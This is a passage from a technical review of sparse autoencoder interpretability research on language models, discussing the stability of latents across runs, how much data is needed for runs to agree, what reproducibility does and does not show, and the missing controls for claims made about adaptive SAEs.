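These experiments used only TopK, so they don't show whether letting L0 vary makes latents more stable. Lim and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that TopK SAEs depended more on their starting weights than L1 SAEs of the same sparsity. That result favours variable L0, while the synthetic recovery tests favour TopK. But L1 penalties also differ from TopK in other ways, such as shrinking activations, so variable L0 may not be why the L1 SAEs depended less on their starting weights.

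Stable latents have similar activations as well as similar directions. At $k = 64$ and $k = 128$, the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next most similar latent. This makes it unlikely that most matches are between latents whose directions are similar by chance.

Lim and colleagues could also predict a latent's stability from a single run. The best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. To their surprise, latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts that every run has to cover.

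Some latents may also be crowded because they share a fault. Absorption, for example, makes the latents for words with the same first letter more alike, which also raises $c_{\text{dec}}$. It could happen the same way in several runs, so the latents that recur most reliably need not be the purest.

### Agreement takes more data than reconstruction

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with SAEs of the same type trained on 500 million. Their criterion is stricter than that of Lim and colleagues. They match latents one to one, separately by encoder and by decoder, and count a latent as shared only if both matches agree and both similarities exceed 0.7. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B:

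| Activations used | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

After 25 million activations, reconstruction was already close to that of the full-data SAE, but most BatchTopK latents still had no strict match. Scores on other tests often went up and down as the amount of data increased. An SAE can therefore seem fully trained by the usual measures long before its individual latents stop changing. This is a particular problem for AdaptiveK because its training is very short.

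The table doesn't show that L1 latents are more reproducible in general. Some of the L1 SAEs in this study had a mean L0 above 1,000, while the BatchTopK SAEs used 80 or 160. A comparison of the two methods would have to match L0.

Part of the effect of more data may come from longer training. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, using each activation once gives about 2,400 steps for 5 million activations and 244,000 for the full set.

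The runs also seem to have begun with the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same number in both SAEs, which would otherwise be very unlikely. As with Ordered SAEs, shared starting weights could account for some of the agreement. In one JumpReLU SAE from *Sanity Checks*, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points after 10% of training, when reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. The shares in the table might be lower with different starting weights. Lim and colleagues did vary the starting weights, but they presented the data in the same order every time, which they expect made matching easier.

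### What agreement can show about the number of latents

A faithful dictionary should be reproducible, but reproducibility does not guarantee faithfulness. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents as the data grow, provided that training finds the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. The theorem does not require the solution to match the language model's features. In the two-feature example of hedging, every run would learn the same single latent, about 17 degrees away from the true feature.

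Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. It can result from a wrong width or L0, but also from too little data, dead latents, or a manifold that several sets of latents can cover equally well.

The number of stable latents also doesn't measure the number of features. In the experiments on Pythia-70M, with the same layer and width, about 5,300 latents were stable at $k = 64$, 4,600 at $k = 128$ and 280 at $k = 256$. Choosing $k$ by stability would have favoured the smallest value tested, whether or not it was right.

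Lim and colleagues gave each language model a dictionary 16 times as wide as its activations, so they didn't compare widths within a model. A better test of dictionary size would be to train several SAEs at each of many widths, with a suitable L0 for each width, and count the latents that recur in every run. A count that levelled off as the width grew would suggest a natural size. Hedging latents can recur too, so the recurring latents would still need to recover known features on synthetic data and have specific effects on a real model.

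The main claims for adaptive SAEs currently rest on these tests:

| Claim | Test used | Result | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing active latents across inputs improves reconstruction | BatchTopK and TopK at equal width and $k$ | Bussmann and colleagues found a gain, Stępień and colleagues almost none | recovery of known features |
| Sharing active latents across inputs finds truer features | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, run on SynthSAEBench | TopK 0.825, BatchTopK 0.489 at $k = 100$ | a score for when latents fire, and a repeat with the benchmark's own recipe |
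| Matching $k$ to a text's complexity gives better SAEs | AdaptiveK against seven other types | better reconstruction at interpolated L0 | a TopK SAE with $k = 215$ and longer training |
| A trained predictor of $k$ gives cleaner latents | SoftSAE at nearly equal L0 | less absorption than TopK from a budget of 40 up, slightly worse reconstruction | repeated runs, random baselines and shuffled values of $k$ |
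| Adding latents one at a time finds better concepts | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, five runs per setting | best reconstruction, poor feature recovery | a version that stops at a chosen error |
| Nested dictionaries have more faithful latents | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, five runs per setting | best recovery of the five types, but worst of four in *Sanity Checks* | a TopK SAE in the same runs and more than one width |
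| Training can find the right dictionary size | SOSAE against a grid search on images of digits | 94 units, compared with 88 | known features, and a dictionary larger than the input dimension |
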